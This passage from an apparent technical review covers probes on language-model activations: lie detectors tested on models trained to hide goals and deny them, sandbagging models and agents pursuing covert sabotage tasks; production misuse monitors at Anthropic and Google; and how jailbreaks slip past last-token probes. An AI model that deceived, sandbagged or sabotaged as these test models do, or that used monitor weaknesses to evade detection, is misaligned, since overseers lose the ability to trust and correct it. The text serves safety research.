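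The type of lie in the training data also mattered, but with no consistent pattern. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. Training on fabrications worked best for one test set and training on omissions for another, and the best type sometimes changed with the layer. Training on all three types together never worked best.

One reason may be that deception is detectable along many directions in the activations. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. They found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Some of these directions may represent things that merely accompany false arguments, but if the signal is this spread out, a single latent is unlikely to capture it.

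### Role-play and spurious correlations

von Klinski and colleagues tested what lie detectors respond to when truth and its usual companions come apart. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, or answering the same questions as a normal assistant.

In the basic version of the test, every falsehood follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the default prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In a stricter version, true and false answers follow the same character prompt.

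They also built three tests in which something that normally accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** Only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options are "(13)" and "[11]".

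The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, counting true answers as the positives.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, trained on role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues, reading the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
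| Trained on DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Apollo's instruction-trained probe does worse than chance when the honest and dishonest answers follow the same prompt, as expected if it mostly detects instructions to be dishonest. The DolusChat probe does much better because its honest and dishonest training examples share their prompts. But it gets the compliance test almost exactly backwards, apparently because it learned to treat answers that do what the prompt asks as truthful.

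The probe that von Klinski and colleagues propose is also a logistic regression, trained on simple facts. They added questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer both violates the instructions and is unlikely. The probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to break those correlations. Its score with the same character prompt is better evidence. On all three models, the probe scored at least 0.900 in both persona tests.

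Other confounders remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Whether the new probe's alarms are correct also depends on the definition of a lie. If role-play doesn't count as lying, every alarm on the flat-earther is false.

These failures come from the labels and training examples, so switching to sparse autoencoder latents wouldn't obviously help. A researcher who used the same examples to choose latents could just as easily pick ones that track obedience instead of deception.

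### Filtering out the directions that don't transfer

One argument for SAEs was that a person could inspect the latents a probe uses and remove the misleading ones. Yoo and Skapars tested a similar idea on deception, using principal components instead of latents. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

Researchers trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on Apollo's role-play data and tested them on the other three datasets. An ordinary probe scored 0.874 on the trader's confirmation, 0.706 on its report and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then split the training activations into components and kept the first 100.

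A search that used labels from the test scenarios measured how much a good choice of components could help. The probe's weights still came only from role-play data. With about 15 components or fewer, the probe reached 0.929 on the report and 0.832 on sandbagging. A probe trained on role-play data could therefore recognise the other kinds of deception if it avoided the wrong components. Selecting components by the probe's own weights did not help, because the components it relied on most transferred no better than the full activations.

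A practitioner wouldn't have labels from the new scenarios, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components by description. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described how the two groups differed and rated how well that difference would generalise. Keeping the 19 best-rated components raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

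Direct evidence that the same kind of filtering works with SAE latents is hard to find. Kantamneni and colleagues pruned latents by description on tasks other than deception and recovered little of the lost performance. Yoo and Skapars report that the early components align better with SAE latents than later ones, so an SAE version seems feasible. But it would have to beat principal components, which don't require training an SAE.

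Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to inspect an existing truth probe. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true. They then ranked the SAE's latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

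Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half the data and tested on the other half. Nearly all the changes for which they reported a direction were from "True" to "False", and the model's answers became no more accurate. The SAE helped show that much of what the probe uses has little effect on the answer. This is useful for understanding the probe, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test whether it leads to a better detector.

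### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

The most worrying case is a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and denies it. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind, for example, assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The models' written reasoning reveals what they hide. As a further check, Cooney and colleagues gave them tasks that use the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

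Before this training, an Apollo-style probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on the same Qwen models when prompts told them to lie. On the models trained to lie, its AUROC fell to 0.75. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. So the probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. The "did you lie?" probe also fell to an AUROC of 0.75, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

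Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results with more data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and they estimate that under 1% of the labels are wrong. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest reply. The transcript alone is enough to label every example.

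They compared four kinds of probe. One averages the scores of logistic regressions from several layers, and another does the same with small neural networks. The EFC probe uses the way activations vary together across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once.

All four probes did well at detecting falsehoods that can't be identified from the transcript alone. In one test, on Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Another test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The axial probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of these, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this last model didn't always believe it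 had the goal, because the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

These scores may overstate the improvement over earlier probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't flagged, which probably removed many unclear cases. A much simpler method, which compares the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, did as well as the axial probe on the hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

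The eighth model shows how role-play could defeat even a good detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but behave normally with free users. On enterprise conversations the probe had an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance, so an auditor who talked only to the free-user persona would have learned nothing from it. That persona may not "believe" it has the goal.

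### Catching sabotage

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that carry out long computer tasks. In some runs, the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on BashArena. The strongest language-model monitors, which saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider for one Qwen agent at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for this false-alarm rate on the test data, an advantage that a deployed monitor wouldn't have.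 The agents were also following instructions to misbehave, and their activations might differ if they had decided to do so themselves.

The linear probe usually scored slightly below the others, but when the agent was Kimi K3, it scored 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, against 0.98 for the EFC and axial probes. Performance on the largest models was still rising at about 153,000 examples, the full training set. These gains came from labelled data and from probes that read more tokens and layers, and the probes still used ordinary activations as input.

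A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many deceptive runs at low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* describes a linear probe for false statements by Gemini agents. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the agents' transcripts, so the probe had no access to Gemini's internal representations. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%.

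People must also trust a probe enough to act on it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators tried to work out which models were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Deception probes gave clearly higher scores on one such model, Cedar, across many tests. In tic-tac-toe, however, they indicated more deception when Cedar played correctly. On another sandbagging model, Oak, the scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password that unlocked its full ability. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, which made their predictions worse.

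## Running a probe as a live safety monitor

Most of the scores so far measure how well a detector ranks examples. A company that monitors live traffic also has to choose a threshold, pay to run the detector on every request, and decide what an alarm should trigger.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its probe catches 90% of the harmful requests (90% recall) and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones.

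correct alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, so a service that blocked every request the probe flagged would block about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

The AUROC gives no warning of this, because it stays the same however rare the harmful requests are. It also counts performance at every possible threshold, including many that no service could use. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.90 and behave very differently:

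- Detector A scores 90 of the 100 harmful requests above every harmless one, and the other ten below every harmless one.
- Detector B scores all 100 harmful requests above 90% of the harmless ones, but below the remaining 10%.

Detector A can catch 90 of 100 harmful requests with no false alarms. Detector B has to flag 99,990 harmless requests to catch any harmful ones, but it then catches all 100. B is the better choice if a more accurate check will examine everything the detector flags, because with A, ten harmful requests would never reach that check.

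### Reusing the model's own activations

Anthropic first guarded Claude with Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models trained on synthetic examples to recognise dangerous content. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe costs far less because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much this saving reduces accuracy (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025). They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 2,500 of these came from red-teamers, people hired to break a system's safeguards, and had led other Claude models to give harmful answers.

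They replaced the ordinary AUROC with a version that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In the ordinary AUROC, the lower range makes up less than a hundredth of the false-alarm axis.

Of the probes that performed well, the one needing the least compute used the highest value of a running average of its token scores. It added about 0.1% to the guarded model's compute, although Cunningham and colleagues call their compute figures for probes illustrative because the model's design is secret. The probe did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model, and worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier tested. Adding a question about biological weapons to the end of the prompt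 and probing the last token worked about as well as the running average, but added 3% to the guarded model's compute.

Linear probes were less accurate than retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which also reuses the model's computation. The retrained layer was nearly as accurate as a separate classifier, and it added about 4% to the model's compute, compared with 25% for the separate classifier.

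### What a second stage changes

The probe was most useful as a filter in front of a stronger classifier. In a two-stage monitor, the probe scores every request and passes on only those above a threshold. The second classifier makes the final decision. The cost is

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless requests that the probe passes on. Harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill. If the probe costs 0.1% of the guarded model, the second classifier costs 100% and the probe passes on 5% of requests, the total is 5.1%.

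In the example of a million requests, suppose the second classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Monitor | Requests reaching stage 2 | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone (90% recall, 1% false alarms) | none | 90 | 9,999 |
| The same probe, then the classifier | 10,089 | about 86 | about 100 |
| A probe with a lower threshold (99% recall, 5.5% false alarms), then the classifier | about 55,094 | about 94 | about 550 |

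Adding the second stage removes 99% of the false alarms but also drops a few correct alarms, and it can't recover the ten harmful requests that the probe missed. Lowering the probe's threshold recovers most of those. A service can tolerate the extra false alarms this causes because a false alarm at the first stage now uses some computing instead of turning a user away. The figures for the second stage are probably optimistic, since the harmless requests that reach it are the ones that look most suspicious.

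Cunningham and colleagues found that using a probe or a retrained last layer as the first stage cut computation more than tenfold, with no significant loss of performance. When the monitor was limited to less than 5% of the guarded model's computation, the running-average probe was the best first stage. Some two-stage monitors beat the large classifier alone. The two detectors made different mistakes, so the probe screened out harmless requests that the classifier would have flagged.

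### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the system that Anthropic built on this design for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. It works as follows:

1. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the conversation and writes its reply, a linear probe scores each token, using activations from all the model's layers.
2. The system keeps a running average of these scores. If the average passes a threshold, it sends the conversation to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5.
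3. The second classifier reads the user's messages and the reply together, because a reply can look harmless without the request that explains it.
4. The system combines the two scores, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

The final decision still uses the probe's output because the mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. The probe alone nearly matched the classifier on these attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

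Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to judge every token as it arrives. Two conversations may open with the same harmless words and only later diverge, one of them into something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Anthropic's researchers therefore weighted the loss at each token t by

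wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the probe's smoothed score before the sigmoid. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can score the harmless opening as harmless even in a conversation labelled harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

The probe uses negligible compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

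The table compares the successive designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
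| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain from the probe is the eightfold drop in compute between the last two rows. The evidence that it also made the system more secure is weak, because red-teamers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts and would have found about two at the previous design's rate.

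The refusal figure for the final system comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the monitor scored real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents that rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system. The drop is about a third when compared with the researchers' own version of the older design, shown in the first row of the table. Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, down from 23.7% for the original classifiers.

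### From biology to cyberattacks

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag cyber misuse as Claude generated responses, and was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. According to SC Media, by the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had a two-stage monitor for cyberattacks, with a probe followed by a classifier.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity, whether or not it looks malicious. For escalated traffic, the probe's verdict and that of a trained language model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

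On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer. False alarms therefore do less harm, and Anthropic has accepted more of them. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards, which cover more than cybersecurity, triggered in under 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. In the system card, Anthropic expects fewer false alarms from Fable 5.1, but still more than from Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cyberattacks. The card gives no separate figures for the probe, so outsiders can't tell how much the probe contributes to the system's performance.

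### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into service against cyberattacks, in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, including the probe with a ten-token sliding window that coped with very long prompts. They chose its threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates:

- 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic
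- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on innocent questions about security

A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Mistakes on security questions count least, since occasionally flagging one is acceptable.

With this threshold, the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of innocent security questions, and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, missed the same share of attacks. It raised fewer false alarms on the coding prompts (0.3%) but more on the security questions (14.1%), and it cost over 10,000 times as much to run. A false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests, so this probe also needs a second stage if its alarms are used to block requests.

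Google's two-stage design accepts requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends those in between to a language model. Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends even the highest-scoring conversations to the second classifier. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to Flash and got a lower error than either the probe or Flash achieved alone, though the error bars were wide. They report that such a combination can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost.

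A probe's design affected its error much more than its starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different starting points and kept the run with the best validation score. For a typical design, this lowered the error by 0.003, while switching from a simple averaging probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

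### A deployed SAE detector

The monitors at Anthropic and Google use raw activations. The only well-documented SAE detector in production looks for personal information in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, which built it, calls it the first known case of a business using SAEs to guard a language model.

The detector runs a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the one that answers the user. It passes that second model's layer 12 activations through an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on English and Japanese text. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Rakuten used only synthetic labelled data for training because it didn't want to train on its customers' personal details.

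The SAE probe found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively. The gap was small on synthetic messages like those used in training and larger on real ones. SAE probes also generally did better when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels. They did not do better on English-only data.

Goodfire was surprised to see SAE probes win and suggests several reasons:

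- The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies.
- The SAE has only eight times as many latents as the activation has entries, against about 32 times in most earlier work, so it may split concepts into fewer fragments.
- The detector labels single tokens, while most earlier tests classified whole prompts.
- Much of the text is in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

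The choice of classifier may also have helped the SAE probe. Decision trees test one input at a time, which suits SAE latents because a single latent can represent a concept, while a single entry of a raw activation usually doesn't. Goodfire tried logistic regression too, but its main raw-activation probe used XGBoost, another tree-based method. The attention probes don't have this disadvantage, and their performance was closer to the SAE probe's on real data.

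A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that, with probes, a company already running the second model can add a detector for another kind of information at almost no cost and without disturbing the existing ones. That argument applies equally to probes on raw activations. The SAE's own advantages are its accuracy on this data and latents that a person can inspect, although Goodfire has not published its analysis of those latents.

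The SAE also needs more compute than a linear probe. It keeps only its strongest latents, but the system has to calculate all 32,768 to find them. That takes about 270 million operations per token, compared with about 8,000 for a linear probe on the same activation, though it is still under 2% of the compute needed to run Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire reports savings of 10 to 500 times relative to prompting commercial language models to do the job, and probes on raw activations would save as much.

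### Evidence that disappears before the last token

A monitor that reads only the end of a prompt can miss a harmful request that the same probe would have caught at an earlier token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks. The last row shows how often the probes flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

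| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Innocent prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda could find the original request inside 279 of the jailbreaks that the probes missed. In all 279, the probe gave a high score on the request's tokens, but the score had fallen below the threshold by the end of the prompt. Larger probes didn't reliably help.

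Taking the highest score across all tokens didn't work either, because it flagged every harmless prompt as well as every jailbreak. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores elsewhere in a prompt were probably unreliable. Smith and colleagues got much better results by reading the end of the user's turn, but their training data included jailbreaks, which suggests that the choice of training examples matters as much as the choice of token.

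Doda recovered most of the missed jailbreaks by modelling how activations change over the course of a prompt. One statistical model learned the typical sequence for harmful prompts and another the sequence for harmless ones. The score for a prompt of T tokens is

score = (1/T) × [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)]

This method caught 97–98% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 6–15% of the innocent prompts, which is far too many to use it for blocking requests. Doda offers it as a way to diagnose the failure.

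### Learning the topic instead of the harm

A probe can also do well in testing by recognising the kind of text that harmful examples tend to come from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) checked for this by testing how well its probes could separate two collections of harmless text. A probe that detects only harm should score about 0.5.

| AUROC on Vicuna 7B | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
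|---|---|---|
| Harmful against harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| One harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was much better at telling the harmless collections apart than at detecting harm. The middle-layer probe detected harm, but it also responded strongly to the source of the text.

This sensitivity makes thresholds unreliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold so that it blocked 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark, which cover subjects similar to those of the harmful prompts, and 15% of another harmless set.

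A first stage that responds to topic can still be useful, and Anthropic's cyber probe escalates security-related traffic by design. But if the share of escalated requests rises from 1% to 26%, the second classifier has to process 26 times as many requests, and most of the saving is lost. A company has to set the threshold on its own traffic and recheck it when that traffic changes. Deliberate evasion is harder to plan for, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

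## Detecting and steering 500 concepts: AxBench and the replies to it

Monitoring only reads a model's activations, while steering changes them, so a direction that works well for one may work badly for the other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the same concepts, using 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

The concepts are text labels that Neuronpedia lists for latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". Each concept therefore has a matching latent, which a language model described in those words. This should favour SAEs if the descriptions are accurate.

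### How AxBench scores detection and steering

For each concept, the training set has 144 examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini writes each positive example by answering an ordinary instruction and working the concept into the answer. The negative examples are Gemma's answers to other instructions. A detector could therefore do well in training just by distinguishing GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's.

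The test set has about 72 examples per concept and adds hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for ones with a second, unrelated meaning, and writes answers that use the second meaning. For the concept of rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. These answers penalise detectors that react to single words or to GPT-4o-mini's style. The test is still not very hard, since a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, has an average AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in machine-written text.

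To test steering, they give the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and add the concept's direction to its activations while it answers. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I), and whether the text is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

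An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model that writes only about the concept gets no credit. The researchers try 14 steering strengths, choose the best one using five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
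| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its text label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, "prompting" means asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept is present. For steering, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.

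### Most of the detection gap comes from choosing the wrong latent

A latent chosen by its text label detects its concept poorly, with an AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used the 144 training examples to pick the latent with the highest AUROC, the test score rose to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe. Only the choice of latent changed, so the SAEs usually had a good detector for the concept, but often under another description. The mislabelled Italy latent was one example, and AxBench suggests that the problem is common. Wu and colleagues say that the descriptions tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

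The probe in this test is also stronger than some of the baselines in the studies of whole-text detection, because it pools token scores instead of raw entries. (The paper describes this pooling as a maximum in its methods section and as a mean in its results section.) With 144 examples, the probe still slightly outperformed the best single latent. An SAE probe that combined several latents might have matched it, but AxBench doesn't include one.

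When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive, F1 fell more for sparse autoencoder latents chosen by text label than for the probe. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the latents' F1 fell from 0.765 to 0.281 and the probe's from 0.908 to 0.675. Wu and colleagues set each threshold to maximize F1 on the test examples, so both methods would score lower in deployment.

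### Why a good probe can steer badly

The methods rank differently on steering. The linear probe, nearly the best detector, scores 0.098, which is below the SAE latents and less than half the score of the difference in means. Choosing the latent with labelled examples helped detection a lot, but it makes steering slightly worse.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two entries and is the sum of a concept with strength s and a distractor with strength d:

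x = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1) = (s + d, d)

A probe for the concept has to cancel the distractor. The weights (1, −1) do this exactly, because (s + d) − d = s. But adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (s + d + 1, d − 1), which raises the concept's strength to s + 2 and also lowers the unrelated distractor's strength to d − 1. Real activations contain many distractors, and a probe may subtract a little of each, in which case steering with its weights disturbs them all.

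The direction that raises s without changing d is (1, 0). If (1, 0) were used as a probe, its output would be s + d, so it would be unreliable whenever the distractor varied. The best direction for detecting the concept therefore differs from the best direction for steering it, and each works poorly for the other task.

The difference in means is often closer to the writing direction. If the distractor has the same average strength in the positive and negative examples, the subtraction cancels it and leaves a multiple of (1, 0). If the positives have on average 1 more of s and 0.5 more of d, the difference is (1.5, 0.5), and adding that vector also adds some of the distractor.

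There is also a way to convert one direction into the other. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the entries vary together, gives the pattern that the concept leaves in the activations. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, the conversion in the example is

[2 1; 1 1] × (1, −1) = (1, 0)

An SAE has one direction for detecting a concept, in its encoder, and another for steering toward it, in its decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make this point in *Steering LLMs?*, citing a 2014 brain-imaging paper by Haufe and colleagues, and expect the decoder to represent concepts more cleanly than the encoder. AxBench uses the SAE's encoder for detection and its decoder for steering, but uses the probe's weights for both. This may explain part of the SAE's lead over the probe in steering, and converting the probe's weights before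 steering with them would have been a fairer test.

Probes don't always steer worse than the difference in means. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared the two on two models and three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and handling facts that conflict with what the model has learned. The probe direction had the higher success rate in four of the six comparisons, including all three on Llama 2 7B. On Gemma 2 2B, its success rate with conflicting facts was only 42%, compared with 41% for no steering and 60% for the difference in means. How much less effective a direction trained for detection is when used for steering evidently depends on the model and the task.

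### ReFT-r1: one direction for both jobs

Wu and colleagues also propose a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction w from the labelled examples. On each token t it computes a reading:

aₜ = ReLU(xₜ·w)

During training, it averages the k largest readings in the text, multiplies w by that average, and adds the result to every activation. It then adjusts w to make the example answers more probable, while penalizing readings outside the top k. Because the size of the added vector depends on the readings, w has to detect the concept as well as produce it.

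The resulting direction detects about as well as a probe and steers more than twice as well as the difference in means. So a single direction can do both reasonably well if it is trained for both. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for compromise than the two dimensions in the example.

Training for the output is not enough. Wu and colleagues also trained a vector only to make the positive answers more probable, and it had the worst steering score of all, 0.026. They fixed the length of every other learned direction at one but couldn't get this vector to work that way, so the scaling may partly explain the low score.

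ReFT-r1 needs the same 144 examples as the other supervised methods, and generating them costs under a cent per concept. It came close to prompting on the 2B model but fell well behind on the 9B model, where prompting improved greatly. If the only goal is to make a model mention a concept, a prompt is simpler and works better than any of these directions.

### The output score

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by looking at the text that activates it, which doesn't show how amplifying it will change the model's output. One latent in Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". Another latent promotes the word "hair", and when it was amplified by a suitable amount,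 the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input tended to be in early layers, while those that mainly affect the output tended to be in later ones. Few latents did both well.

To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score for each latent:

1. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. Keep the 20 tokens that score highest.
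2. Run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest as the next token. Record its rank r and its probability p.
3. Amplify the latent strongly and repeat step 2.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, each run gets the value

P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. Suppose V is 250,000. Without amplification, the best of the 20 tokens has a rank of 5,000 and a probability near zero, so P is about 0. With amplification, it has a rank of 1 and a probability of 0.6, so P and the output score are both about 0.6. The rank hardly matters in practice, because a token with a probability of 0.1 or more can't rank lower than tenth. The score is essentially the rise in probability of the latent's favourite word.

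This calculation needs no labelled examples and takes about six seconds per latent. It also doesn't use the latent's text label, so a latent with a high output score can still produce output that doesn't match its label.

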